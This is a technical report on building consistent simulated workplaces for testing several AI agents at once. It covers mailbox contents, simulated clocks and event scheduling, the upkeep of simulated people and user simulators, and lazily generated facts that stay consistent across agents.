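Most messages in a real inbox need no action from its owner, and a test without such messages is too easy. In Chen and colleagues' simulated workplace, the mailboxes also contain settled requests, requests to colleagues and general background. Across 51 runs, agents listed 1,663 tasks that weren't theirs. About 60% of these were requests that somebody had already answered, and 28% belonged to a colleague. Of the settled requests they listed, Grok 4.7 treated 88% as still open and GPT-5.6 Sol only 9%. This difference would not have shown up if the mailboxes had contained only open requests. The threads have to be complete, though, because an agent is right to treat a request as open if the answer is missing from its mailbox.

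The mailbox that Singh and colleagues built has only 65 messages, but they are well linked. Senders appear among the contacts and meeting guests, and project discussions lead to tasks and meetings. The messages are new, but their themes come from the public archive of emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The mailbox's owner has the name of a real Enron manager, Vince Kaminski. Invented names would be safer, because a model trained on the archive might recognise him.

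A single fact can appear in many old messages. In some versions of *Trilemma*, a third data scientist, Emily, has time to help. The researchers first cleared her "busy" status but left older messages in which she was still assigned to another project. In a later version, they edited those messages so that the project would end on Friday, and had Emily offer her help on Monday morning. Agents do check old messages. In one run, Bob's agent wondered whether both women were avoiding him, looked through his messages with them, found them friendly and dropped the idea.

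The amount and timing of messages should also be realistic. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) has models play the owners of mailboxes. It tells them to ignore what the real owner would ignore, not to send far more than usual, and to choose when to check for mail next based on the owner's habits. Realistic traffic isn't always sensible. Papadopoulos and colleagues analysed an existing dataset of 1.4 million Moltbook posts and found that about half mentioned a token that spammers were promoting.

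Messages that a tester writes in advance can become false during the run. A stock report scheduled for eleven o'clock might list 100 units in the warehouse, although the warehouse agent shipped 20 at ten. The tester can leave the number blank and have the software fill it in from the world-state store when it sends the report. Other messages need a condition. A reminder to pay an invoice should go out only if the accounts agent hasn't paid it.

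## How is time kept consistent?

Everything in a shared world that carries a date should take it from one simulated clock. This mostly requires careful engineering. The harder problem is deciding how fast the clock should run when several agents think at different speeds and a slow language model answers some of their requests.

Agents can read the time in many places:

- The system clock, which an agent with a command line can check at any moment.
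- The dates on files, and the creation and change dates in database rows.
- Mail headers, where each server that handles a message adds its own time.
- Security certificates, which are valid only between two dates. If the simulated date is in March and the mail server's certificate dates from October, the agent's software will normally refuse to connect.
- Web pages, which may show today's news.
- The delay before a tool answers, if the agent checks the clock before and after.

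Suppose the warehouse agent saves a stock report at 9:40 simulated time and emails the buying agent about it. The mail program uses simulated time, but the file server uses real time, which is 15:25. The buying agent gets the email at 9:41, opens the report and sees that it was saved at 15:25, more than five hours later than the current simulated time.

Agents also make their own mistakes about time. In one trial of Memphis, the simulated city that Ahmed and Khalil built, the agent misread the time zone and sent its workers home an hour early. The auditor still judged the trial fair. If the simulation's clocks had disagreed, it would have been much harder to tell whether the mistake came from the agent or the simulation.

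### Simulated time

A discrete-event simulation treats the world as a series of events at separate moments and skips the time between them. Misra, in *Distributed Discrete-Event Simulation*, a survey from 1986, describes the usual method. The program keeps a clock and a list of future events, and repeats three steps:

1. Take the earliest event off the list.
2. Carry it out, which may add later events to the list or cancel some.
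3. Move the clock to the time of that event.

At nine o'clock, the trading company's list might hold a delivery at eleven and a payment reminder at twelve. If the accounts agent pays the invoice at ten, the program cancels the reminder. Misra also mentions time-driven simulation, where the clock advances in equal ticks and the program carries out whatever is due at each tick.

A simulated event never happens if it isn't given a time. In another Memphis trial, the agent ordered eight light strips online for delivery on Sunday. The world model, which simulates the city, never set an arrival time, and the agent cancelled the order at 16:25. The auditor estimated a roughly 40% chance that the agent ended up with fewer lamps because of this omission. A simulator should therefore put a delivery on the list as soon as somebody promises it.

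An AI agent's requests are hard to place in such a list, because nobody knows when the next one will come until the model has finished writing it.

Sometimes the order of events matters more than the time of day. Lamport showed how to number events so that a cause always gets a lower number than its effects, without a real clock. Each participant keeps a counter, called a logical clock, and raises it between events. Every message carries the sender's count, and the recipient raises its own counter above that number. If the buying agent sends an email at count 7 and the warehouse agent is at count 3, the warehouse agent moves to 8 when it receives the email. However, an event with a lower number may have had no influence on one with a higher number.

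Logical clocks belong in the tester's log. Agents expect ordinary times, and if these come from several servers, the servers' clocks have to agree closely. Lamport worked out that two clocks must differ by no more than about the time the fastest message takes. If an email takes two seconds and the clocks differ by five seconds, the email can be stamped as arriving before it was sent. Lamport's method for keeping clocks together only moves them forward, which is a good rule for a simulator too.

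### Waiting or rolling back

Simulating many participants at once is an old problem. Misra estimated that simulating 15 minutes of a large telephone exchange meant handling nearly 10 million messages, so researchers wanted to divide such work among many computers. Each computer then has its own clock, and some clocks run ahead of others. In lecture slides, Fujimoto distinguishes conservative methods, which wait until it is safe to continue, from optimistic ones, which continue without waiting and repair mistakes afterwards.

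In *Distributed Simulation*, Chandy and Misra (1979) proposed a conservative method. Every message carries its simulated time, and a participant may advance to a given time only when it has complete information up to that time from everyone who can send it messages. Suppose the warehouse agent asks for the stock at 9:03 while the buying agent is still thinking at 9:01. The simulator can't answer yet, because the buying agent might reserve 20 units at 9:02.

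If every part of the simulation is waiting for another part, the simulation gets stuck. Chandy and Misra's remedy was an empty message that means "nothing from me before 9:05". Their later paper, *Asynchronous Distributed Simulation via a Sequence of Parallel Computations*, describes a method that lets the simulation get stuck, detects this and gets it moving again.

In a test with AI agents, the same information is available without extra messages if thinking takes as long in simulated time as in real time. A model that started writing at 9:01 and has been writing for two minutes can't make a request dated before 9:03. An agent sleeping until its next email can't act before that email arrives.

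Jefferson's *Virtual Time* (1985) takes the optimistic approach. Each participant works through the messages it has and regularly saves its state. If a message arrives with a timestamp earlier than the participant's current simulated time, the participant goes back to the last state saved before that timestamp and continues from there. It also sends an "antimessage" for each message it should not have sent. The antimessage cancels the original, and if the recipient has already acted on the original, the recipient rolls back too.

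For the trading company, this would mean reporting a stock of 100 units to the warehouse agent at 9:03. If the buying agent then turned out to have reserved 20 units at 9:02, the simulator would have to delete that figure from the warehouse agent's context, and everything the agent thought and did afterwards. If the warehouse agent had emailed the accounts agent about the stock, the simulator would have to rewind the accounts agent too. Correcting only the stock record would leave both agents with a figure of 100 that nothing in the simulated world explains.

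Rewinding a context is easy if the tester controls the software that runs the agents, since a context is only text. But Jefferson assumed that each event is a deterministic computation, and a language model may well do something different the second time. The discarded version might contain the lie or the suspicion that the test was meant to detect. Jefferson also argued that discarded work wastes nothing because the processor would otherwise have been idle, but discarded work costs money when a model is billed by the token.

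Jefferson's rule is to hold back output to the outside until the simulation can no longer roll back past the point where it produced that output. If a tester applies this rule to everything the agents see, the agents never need rewinding, but the simulator has to wait before each answer, as in the conservative method. Waiting is probably the better choice for most shared worlds. Rolling back makes more sense inside the simulator, before any agent has seen a result.

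### Stopping the clock for several agents

In Ahmed and Khalil's Memphis, an hour of the agent's work takes an hour of simulated time. The clock pauses during each call to the world model, which doesn't affect other agents because there is only one. When the agent decides to wait, the clock skips forward. The world model sets a delivery time for each of its outputs, and a server delivers them at those times. A trial covers seven hours of simulated work and takes GPT-6.1 Sol 4 to 10 hours. In the final round, each trial needed 137 to 255 calls to the world model.

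With more agents, the tester has to choose whose clock stops. Suppose the trading company grows to ten agents, each working for a minute between requests, and the renderer takes 20 seconds per answer.

If the clock stops for every agent, the ten requests in each simulated minute add 200 seconds of stopped time. An eight-hour working day then takes almost 35 hours, compared with under 11 for a single agent. The other nine agents must also pause while one answers, but a tester usually can't pause a commercial model mid-sentence.

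If the clock stops only for the agent that made the request, the agents' clocks drift apart. Suppose two agents start at 9:00, and in the first real hour the first makes 90 requests and the second makes 15. If the first agent's clock stops for a total of 30 minutes and the second's for 5, they end the hour reading 9:30 and 9:55 respectively. By the first agent's clock, an email from the second would then arrive 25 minutes before its sending time.

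The clock could also keep running, but if one renderer answers the requests one at a time, the agents will soon wait about 140 seconds for a simple stock lookup.

A better design records how long each agent thought, timestamps its request accordingly and handles the requests in order of simulated time. The agents can then think while the renderer works, instead of all pausing together. If two requests are known to involve different records, the software can also answer them in parallel. The working day would take a little under 11 hours in the best case, where no agent has to wait for another.

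Calling the renderer less often also helps. If coded functions answer nine out of ten requests almost instantly, even the design that stops everybody's clock needs only about 11 hours. Emails don't need a pause. When a simulated supplier is due to reply in 40 minutes, the renderer has plenty of time to write the reply.

Jumping ahead has a similar problem, because the clock can jump only when every agent is waiting. If each agent spends 80% of the day waiting, a test with one agent can skip 80% of the day. A test with ten agents that wait at independent times can skip only about 11%.

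Moving a real application's server clocks forward three hours at once may log users out and start every scheduled job together. Advancing the clocks from one event to the next lets each job run at its proper time. However, some software measures delays with an internal timer that ignores changes to the clock.

### Turn-based, real-time and event-driven tests

| Design | When the clock moves | Main weakness with several agents |
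|---|---|---|
| Turn-based | After an agent acts, or after each round | The order of turns decides who gets the last item in stock |
| Real-time | All the time | Slow simulators and busy servers change the results |
| Event-driven | To the next event, once nothing earlier can happen | The software has to time every action by every agent |

Many existing tests are turn-based. *ARE*, the paper on Meta's Agents Research Environments, gives the example of Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a small business. Time advances only when the agent acts, and the agent learns about all new events, such as customers' purchases, once every simulated morning. This is enough to test whether the agent can plan its stock, but not whether it reacts in time when an order arrives while it is busy.

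Meta's platform combines the other two designs. Its clock runs while the agent works on a task, so a message can arrive while the agent is thinking. The agent sees the message before its next step. When the agent calls a "wait" tool, the simulation jumps from event to event, which lets scenarios that last hours finish in minutes. The clock also stops between tasks, while the agent waits for the user's next instruction.

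Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta, pauses its simulated clock while the model writes, then moves it forward by the time a successful response took. It leaves out delays from repeated server errors so that an overloaded server doesn't count against the model. Commercial models scored lower when run in real time, largely because their providers limited the number of requests.

Gaia2 has a group of tasks, of up to five minutes each, that depend on timing. In one, the agent asks some colleagues who will order a cab, and must order one itself if nobody has answered after three minutes. The researchers ran these tasks under the usual rule and again with a fixed one second for every action:

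| Model | Thinking time counts | Every action takes one second |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8.2% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0% | 34.4% |

The choice of clock reversed the order of the two models. GPT-5 with high reasoning had the best overall score in the benchmark, but its long reasoning made it act too late. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning completed 5.2% of the timed tasks under the usual rule. These models are from 2025 and newer ones may do much better, but the choice of clock can still favour a fast model or a slow one.

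This matters even more when agents compete. If two buying agents want the last 90 units, the advantage goes to the faster thinker when the simulation counts thinking time, but to the one that needs fewer actions when every action takes one second. A tester who wants to predict how agents will perform in deployment should count thinking time, and probably server delays too if the deployed agents will face them.

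Gaia2 mostly avoids the problem of keeping several clocks consistent. In its multi-agent tasks, a main agent instructs agents that stand in for apps. According to *Gaia2*, these app agents run only when the main agent calls them, and report back when they finish.

### Delays that look wrong

A language model can detect a delay only from timestamps, so a simulator can hide a 20-second pause by stopping every clock the agent can read. If one of those clocks keeps running, an agent that checks it before and after a request will detect the extra 20 seconds.

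Delays can also look wrong when all the clocks agree, most obviously when a simulated person answers too fast. If a simulated supplier always replies within a minute, and real suppliers do so 2% of the time, a quick reply is 50 times as likely in the simulation as in reality. A fixed ten-minute delay only replaces this cue with another, because a supplier who always takes exactly ten minutes is just as strange. One agent may get too few replies to notice the pattern, but ten agents who compare their mailboxes could see it within a morning.

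To avoid the shared slowdowns described earlier, the tester can keep the renderer's workload out of simulated time altogether and decide each delay separately.

The best source for these delays is a log from the deployed system. A simulator can draw each supplier's reply time from the logged times, so that some answers come in two minutes and others after the weekend. It should save each draw in the world-state store. It shouldn't draw every delay independently, because if a supplier is on holiday, both the buying agent and the accounts agent should have to wait.

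Ahmed and Khalil fitted their simulated ride times to the 24 rides that the real workers took. The median simulated ride lasted 1.57 times as long as the app had estimated, which was within the real range. But all 44 long rides in the simulation were late, compared with 4 of 6 in reality, so an agent could have learned that long rides are never on time.

With only five promised times logged, the real technicians' true rate of lateness could be anywhere from 27% to 85% (a 90% interval). Ahmed and Khalil estimate that determining the rate to within ten percentage points would take about 65 cases.

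Whether such errors matter depends on how much spare time the agents have. The simulated technicians who did the wiring were never late, so Ahmed and Khalil replayed the trials in which the agent had received advice, with technicians who were late as often as the real ones. Delays of 30 to 60 minutes reduced the number of lamps per trial by only about 0.04, because the agents had ordered the wiring days before they needed it. Delays of about two hours on the day of collection reduced it by 1.2 to 2.3, out of an average of 9.2.

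## How do simulated people stay consistent?

A simulated person stays consistent if every conversation with them starts from one stored record of who they are, what they know and what they have promised. But real people contradict themselves, forget things and lose patience. Language models do this far less by default, so the simulator has to add such lapses deliberately.

Suppose Nadia, a simulated clerk who takes orders for a supplier, promises the buying agent delivery on Tuesday. An hour later, she tells the accounts agent that the same goods will arrive on Friday. A real clerk could easily do this. The supplier's van might have broken down in between, she might have misremembered, or she might have said Tuesday to please the buying agent. If an agent asked her about the two dates, her answer would depend on the reason.

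The contradiction is a fault if nothing happened and the model playing Nadia picked a different day the second time. When the agents complain, the model has to invent an explanation, and it may give each agent a different one.

Ordinary conversation is full of lapses. For *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) had models continue 300 excerpts from real meetings and debates. They looked for ten kinds of lapse, including contradictions, misunderstandings and evasive answers. On a ten-point scale for consistency, a judging model rated the real continuations 5.2 on average. The simulated ones averaged between 8.2 and 9.8, depending on the model and how many turns it wrote at once.

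### What a person's record contains

Five things have to persist for a person who deals with several agents over several days:

| What persists | Example from Nadia's record | Possible fault without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable facts | She works Monday to Thursday, and the supplier has one van | She answers her desk phone on a Friday |
| What she knows, and from whom | The buying agent told her about the order at 9:10 | She mentions a budget that only the company's agents have discussed |
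| Promises | At 9:20, she promised the buying agent Tuesday | She promises the accounts agent Friday |
| Where she is | In the loading bay until noon | She signs for goods in one town while taking a call in another |
| How she writes | Short messages without a greeting | She sends one agent formal letters and another agent jokes |

Facts that don't change are the easiest to keep consistent. In *MemAudit* (2026), a test of what agents learn about their users, each simulated user has a profile and 31 further items, such as skills, past events and preferences. The researchers generated these once and left them unchanged. One model can also play several characters with different memories. *Fixed-Persona SLMs with Modular Memory* (2025) does this for game characters, such as innkeepers, by keeping their past conversations and knowledge in separate stores.

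The source of each fact matters because Nadia may have to say who told her something. The software can also use it to keep facts she couldn't know out of the model's prompt. *Staying In Character* (2026) applies this kind of limit to characters from eight novels. General knowledge is harder to restrict because the model already has it from training. According to *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), models given that instruction easily answered vocabulary and reasoning questions that real pupils find difficult. Similarly, a simulated forklift driver might give the accounts agent expert advice on import duties that a real driver probably couldn't.

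When Nadia promises a delivery, the agents learn what she said, but no goods move. *Long-Lived Characters, Local Inference* (2026), another study of game characters, likewise distinguishes a promised gift from a completed transfer. The promised day therefore belongs in Nadia's record, and the actual delivery day belongs in the simulator's list of future events. She can then promise Tuesday in good faith and deliver on Thursday.

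### When two agents call at once

If each of Nadia's conversations had its own model session, each session would make up missing details independently, as with a carrier's name. The session with the accounts agent would contain nothing about Tuesday, so Nadia could easily give that agent a different day.

With a shared record, the software can handle two simultaneous messages in sequence:

1. It puts both messages in Nadia's queue, in order of simulated time.
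2. It gives the model her record and the buying agent's message.
3. The model drafts a reply and a change to the record, such as "promised Tuesday to the buying agent".
4. The software saves the change and then sends the reply.
5. It gives the model the updated record and the accounts agent's message.

It is realistic for a simulated person to handle one request at a time, although this would slow down a database. If both agents phone Nadia at the same time, one of them should get a busy signal or her voicemail. A supplier with ten clerks needs a record for each clerk and one order book that they all share.

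*Personalize-then-Store* (2026) uses a lighter method, giving the model that plays a user a summary of facts from earlier sessions at the start of each new one. A summary is enough for Nadia's complaints about the weather, but it could change "Tuesday" to "early next week", so dates, amounts and order numbers should be stored exactly in their own fields.

A second model can check Nadia's replies before they go out. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a judging model compares each new line with the same speaker's earlier lines and lists any clear conflicts. For a shared world, this check has to cover all of her conversations. It should also let a contradiction through if her record contains a reason for it, such as the broken van.

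### Mistakes at a measured rate

In Memphis, Ahmed and Khalil's simulation of two workers in Cairo, each person is in one place at a time, and parts move only when somebody carries them. The workers know only what they have learned or can see, so they can't report on the stock of a shop across the city without going there or calling.

These rules don't make the workers fallible. When the instructions left it to the language model that simulates the city to decide when workers made mistakes, it produced nine, all late reports or detours of a few minutes. The model was also lenient with the agent. In an early version, the agent taped light strips inside card tubes, a design it had never tested, and the lamps worked every time.

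Ahmed and Khalil counted about 0.45 mistakes per hour for one real worker and 0.76 for the other. Ordinary software now decides at random whether each simulated worker has made a mistake since the last call to the model. It also picks the kind of mistake (misreading an instruction, taking a wrong turn, or changing route without saying so) in the proportions they saw in the real chats. The model then works the mistake into events. The software uses a rate of 0.65 rather than 0.76 for the second worker, a discrepancy they found only after the final round. At the software's rates, the two workers together should make about 7.7 mistakes in a seven-hour trial, and they made 5 to 9 in the final trials.

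The model still determines how much delay a mistake causes. In four audits that a human reviewer checked, the auditing model flagged a delay as too short four times. The reviewer rejected all four objections, noting in some cases that the delays, of 2 to 8 minutes, were realistic.

For shops and other people, the model has a list of setbacks from the real attempt and instructions to let them happen equally often. It followed some rates better than others:

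| Event | Real attempt | Final simulated trials |
|---|---|---|
| A shop can't supply an item when a worker first asks | 12 of 19 (63%) | 289 of 348 (83%) |
| A seller's claim about a product is wrong | 4 of 9 (44%) | 10 of 38 (26%) |
| A worker's photo needs a retake or a follow-up question | 9 of 53 (17%) | 47 of 330 (14%) |
| A shop or technician misses a promised time | 3 of 5 (60%) | 6 of 26 (23%) |

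The real counts are small, so only the difference in the first row is clear. An average can also hide who causes the setbacks. In the simulation, all six missed promises came from one shop, which withdrew an offer within an hour. A builder should therefore give each simulated person their own rate of lateness.

Telling a model to make mistakes at a human rate is less reliable than using software to sample the mistakes. Kamoi and colleagues gave models a list of lapses and told them to make each one as often as it had occurred in the real conversation so far. When GPT-4.1 wrote one turn at a time, this instruction lowered its consistency score from 8.2 to 1.3, far below the human score of 5.2. When it wrote 30 turns at once, the instruction had almost no effect. GPT-5.1 scored 4.6 when writing one turn at a time, close to the human score, but its speakers misunderstood each other unnaturally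 often.

### How well do simulated users match real ones?

Much of the evidence comes from τ-bench, a customer service test in which a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight or return a purchase. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 of these tasks. Their 100-point index combines behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0.

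The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers tended to give all the details at the start and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. In the trading company, a supplier like this would put the order number, quantity and date in its first email, so the agents would never have to work out together what the supplier meant.

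*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's score also depends on which model simulates the customer. The same agent completed 67.0% of τ-bench's retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The customer alone was responsible for 62.2% of 45 failed conversations with people, compared with 40.0% of 45 failed conversations with simulated customers. Tests with simulated people may miss many of the problems that real people cause.

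Giving a simulated person something to look at can make them more reliable. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives a phone company's simulated customer a simulated phone and 30 tools for checking and changing it, such as one for turning off airplane mode. The agent has its own tools for the company's customer database. The customer and the agent can both change the shared world, so when the agent enables roaming on the customer's line, the customer's phone can roam.

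If the agent asks what the status bar shows, the simulated customer can read it from the phone instead of making something up. Reviewers found errors by the simulated customer in 16% of these conversations, compared with 40% in retail and 47% in airline tasks, where the customer had no tools. Errors serious enough to prevent success occurred in 6%, 12% and 13% respectively. The tasks differed in other ways too, and the 16% comes from only 50 conversations, but the approach would suit Nadia. If she has to look up the next free delivery slot in an order book, she should give both agents the same day.

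Some later tests found even fewer errors. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), the simulated user made a serious error in 4 of 194 conversations, and in *AppWorld-UL* (2026), reviewers judged 4 of 312 replies incorrect. But these checks count individual mistakes, so a simulated customer who is unrealistic because they are always polite and well prepared would still pass.

Simulated people can also lose track of what they want. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) reports that a standard simulated user failed in 137 of 500 workflows. In half of its failures, it drifted from the goal, for instance by skipping a step or switching to a fallback too early. An improved method reduced failed workflows to 34.

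A check of the final records won't catch every such error. *ARGUS* (2026) gives examples in which the task ended in the right state even though the simulated user had taken a shortcut. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, also screens the caller's behaviour for extra requests, repeated requests and calls that end too early. In a shared world, a simulated customer who orders twice by mistake changes the stock that every other agent sees, so the tester may have to discard the whole run.

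### Many people with one voice

Simulated people can each be consistent and still sound alike. Zhou and colleagues found that 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Suppose the trading company's agents compare one message from each of 20 outsiders. If the same rates applied, the chance of finding no short message would be about 0.1% with real people and 82% with GPT-4o. Together, the messages could strongly suggest that the outsiders were simulated, even if no single message looked odd.

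Giving every simulated person a different personality can make the test less accurate. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the simulated people's habits became more human, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, found that simulated customers can score well on a measure of natural behaviour and still misrepresent how often an agent succeeds. They compared several methods with 483 conversations between people and an agent, which succeeded in 61% of them. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the customer without a persona, the success rate was off by 21 percentage points. With personas from a method that scored best on one measure of natural behaviour, it was off by 34. With their own method, CUE, which derives instructions from the differences between real users'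 messages and a model's generic ones, it was off by 12. They recommend checking directly whether agents succeed and fail with simulated users as they do with people.

A single voice also represents some people better than others. Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Results with simulated customers were also further from those with AAVE speakers than from those with Standard American English speakers.

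Simulated people may also agree too easily. If every supplier accepts the buying agent's first offer, the agents learn nothing about negotiating and may wonder why. The tester can set each supplier's lowest price before the run and have the software reject any deal below it.

Models also remember too much to simulate people accurately. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 people and nine models the same ten memory tasks. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated 20, the longest sequence in the comparison. Telling the models to imitate human memory usually helped little, but limiting them to four short notes brought their scores much closer to people's. However, *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (2026) found that models with limited memory get different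 questions wrong than people do, even when their overall accuracy is similar.

Forgetting has to be consistent too. If Nadia, a simulated clerk, can't remember a discount when the buying agent asks, she shouldn't quote it exactly to the accounts agent ten minutes later, unless she has looked it up or somebody has reminded her. Her record should include what she has forgotten. Her old emails should stay intact, since she can still search her mailbox for things she has forgotten.

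### Writing people out of the scenario

The simplest remedy is to simulate fewer people. The buying agent can order from a web shop that sends automatic confirmations, the warehouse agent can follow a delivery on a tracking page, and a manager can be on holiday with an automatic reply. Ordinary code can handle all of this without a model.

Some outsiders can also stay silent. In the real Cairo attempt, about 60 calls and emails and four web forms produced no usable quote, partly because of faulty tools.

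Removing people can make a test much easier, though. Barres and colleagues tried a version with no customer, where the agent received a written description of the problem and operated the phone itself. Success rates were 18 percentage points higher for GPT-4.1 and 25 points higher for o4-mini than when the agent had to guide the customer. A tester can probably replace Nadia with an order form to see how three agents share a budget, but needs to keep her to see how they deal with a supplier who breaks a promise.

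## How much of the world needs to be consistent?

A simulated world needs to be consistent only in the facts that agents have seen and whatever those facts imply. This report calls that observation-scoped consistency. For example, a simulated supplier might have a list of 2,000 prices. If the agents read 40 of them, the other 1,960 can stay undecided. But once an agent has read a price, the simulator must keep to it, and the price must be consistent with everything seen by any other agent the first could exchange information with.

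Researchers have proved that deciding facts one at a time works perfectly or almost perfectly for some very large mathematical objects. Nobody has proved this for a simulated office, where the simulator can reach a point at which every option for the next fact contradicts something it has already decided.

### Who could compare notes?

Two observations have to agree if the same agent could learn of both. For example, if the buying and accounts agents both report to a manager's agent, the manager's agent can notice that they quote different prices, even if the two can't write to each other. An agent can also learn of an observation through a shared file, or from a simulated clerk who mentions what another caller told her. The information may arrive late, for instance when an agent opens an old note a week later.

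The scope of a fact therefore includes everyone who can read it and everyone they could tell, directly or through others. It should also include the program that grades the agents.

In the trading company, all agents share a mail server, so the scope of nearly every fact is the whole company. Narrower scopes are useful when a tester runs several companies that can't reach each other. Each company could then get different prices from a supplier of the same name.

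### Generating a fact on first read

When an agent asks for a fact, the simulator goes through these steps:

1. Look for the fact in the world-state store. If it is there, return it.
2. If not, collect everything that agents in the same scope have already seen, along with the rules of the world.
3. Check whether this information already determines the answer. If so, calculate it.
4. Otherwise, draw a value that leaves at least one way to complete the rest of the world.
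5. Save the value, then send it to the agent.

The software must save a value only if none has already been saved for that fact. Otherwise, two agents who ask at the same moment could get different answers. Once a value is saved, it changes only if something in the simulated world changes it, such as a price rise.

Suppose the supplier's list has five items, priced in whole dollars, and an email states that one of each costs $100 in total:

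| What an agent reads | Price | Left for the unread items |
|---|---|---|
| Buying agent reads item A | $30 | $70 for four |
| Accounts agent reads item B | $25 | $45 for three |
| Warehouse agent reads item C | $20 | $25 for two |
| Buying agent reads item D | $10 | $15 for one |

Nobody has read the price of item E, but it has to be $15. If the simulator generated a price of $18 without taking the email into account, the agents could add up the list and find that the total is $3 too high.

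The simulator also has to draw each price with the probability it would have if the whole list already existed. If it instead treated every amount still possible as equally likely, the first item read would cost $48.50 on average and the last two about $7 each. Whatever an agent looked up first would tend to be expensive, and agents who compared results might notice.

### Random functions and huge random objects

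Cryptographers use the same method in their proofs. They often imagine a random function, a table with an independent random answer for every possible input. For 256-bit inputs, the table would have about 10⁷⁷ rows. With lazy sampling, the table starts empty. When somebody asks about a new input, the program draws an answer and saves it, then repeats it whenever the same input comes up again. Since the answers are independent, drawing them late gives exactly the same probabilities as drawing them all at the start, so observers can't tell the difference, even if many of them share the table and compare answers.

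Prices that add up to a known total aren't independent, so they need more than this. *On the Implementation of Huge Random Objects* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Nussboim, 2010; first presented in 2003) examines when a small program can answer questions about a structured object far too large to generate. It calls such a program indistinguishable if an observer who asks a limited number of questions can't tell it from the full object, and truthful if its answers always come from an object of the right type.

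A simulator can look right without being truthful. Suppose it draws 100 order numbers at random from a million and doesn't check for repeats. Only about 0.5% of runs will contain a repeat, so few observers would ever notice, but order numbers should be unique, so the simulator isn't truthful. Goldreich and colleagues argue that truthfulness matters because a flaw that one party can't detect may be visible to another with more computing power or extra information. In a shared world, the other party could be an agent who holds the delivery notes for two orders with the same number.

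One of their results deals with totals. Imagine a supplier with about a million past deliveries, each of which was late with a probability of one half. An agent may ask about a single delivery, or how many were late in any consecutive range. The program works from the top down:

- It draws the total number of late deliveries, with the same probabilities as if it had tossed a million coins.
- It splits this total between the first and second half of the deliveries.
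- It keeps splitting, but only in the parts that the question touches.

Counting the possible arrangements gives the probability of each split. If four of eight deliveries were late, the chance that exactly two of them are among the first four is 36/70, or 51%, and the chance that none are is 1/70. For a million deliveries, the program can answer any question about a range by adding up at most 39 blocks. The parts always add up to the whole, and the probabilities are only very slightly off.

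This program keeps no record of earlier questions. It takes its random draws from a fixed source, so the same question always gets the same answer. Bogdanov and Wee, in *A stateful implementation of a random function supporting parity queries over hypercubes*, let the program keep a record, which brings it closer to the five steps above. Their observers ask whether the number of 1s in a group defined by a pattern, such as "all unpaid foreign orders", is odd or even. The program first checks whether earlier answers settle the question. For example, if a 1 marks a late order, and the number of late orders is odd overall but even among domestic orders, it must be odd among foreign orders. Otherwise, the program uses a fresh random bit.

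Bogdanov and Wee proved that the answers have exactly the right probabilities. Recognising implied answers was the difficult part, since a short pattern can describe an enormous group, but they found a method that takes only polynomial time.

### Local access

Later researchers call this kind of service local access. Biswas, Rubinfeld and Yodpinyanee (2017), in *Local Access to Huge Random Objects through Partial Sampling*, provided it for random networks, with no limit on the number of questions. An observer can ask whether two members are connected, ask for a member's next contact, or ask for a random contact. If observers could ask only the first kind of question, a coin toss would answer it. Supporting all three is much harder, because naming a member's next contact also rules out everyone skipped over.

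They also handle a random path that moves up or down by one at each step, never falls below zero and ends where it began. The path resembles the balance of an account that can't be overdrawn. The program can give the balance at any moment without generating all the earlier payments. *Local Access to Random Walks* (2021) continues this work.

Another of their results is especially relevant to agents with separate simulators. The task is to colour the nodes of a network so that no two neighbours have the same colour, which is like assigning rooms to meetings so that no two overlapping meetings share a room. Several copies of the program can agree on every colour without communicating, as long as they have the same network and the same random bits. The proof requires at least nine times as many colours as the largest number of neighbours any node has. If each meeting can overlap with up to five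 others, that is at least 45 rooms.

*Random local access for sampling k-SAT solutions* (Dong and Mani, 2024) extends this to a much more general problem. Its world consists of yes-or-no facts and rules, each of which forbids one combination of values for k facts. The program can quickly reveal any fact of a random valid world without storing earlier answers, but the proof works only if each fact appears in at most about 2^(k/400) rules. Ignoring constant factors, each rule would have to mention at least 400 facts for a fact to appear in even two rules.

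Office rules don't work like this. "Every shipped order has an invoice" involves two facts, and a single order is subject to many such rules. Nobody has written down how probable each plausible company is either, so it isn't clear what probabilities a simulator would have to match. Agents also communicate in ordinary language. If a supplier writes that its prices are lower than last year's, this limits every price on both years' lists, and no program can reliably work out everything such a sentence implies.

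### Dead ends

A simulator can avoid every visible contradiction and still reach a point where no consistent answer is left. Suppose a company has two meeting rooms and three meetings, and the second meeting overlaps with both of the others. An agent asks about the first meeting, and the simulator puts it in room 1. Another asks about the third, which doesn't overlap with the first, and the simulator puts it in room 2. Now there is no room for the second meeting, although there would have been if the first and third shared a room.

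Dong and Mani call a set of decided facts feasible if at least one complete solution contains them all. The fourth step of the algorithm has to check that the set remains feasible with the new value added, not just compare that value with the facts already revealed. This check is NP-complete in general, so it can become very slow in a world with many interlocking rules.

Statements by simulated people can cause the same problem. Suppose the agents have read only items A and B, at $30 and $25, and the supplier's clerk writes that nothing on the list costs less than $20. Both prices fit her claim, but the three remaining items would together have to cost at least $60, and only $45 is left. The software should reject this draft of her message, unless the clerk is supposed to be wrong.

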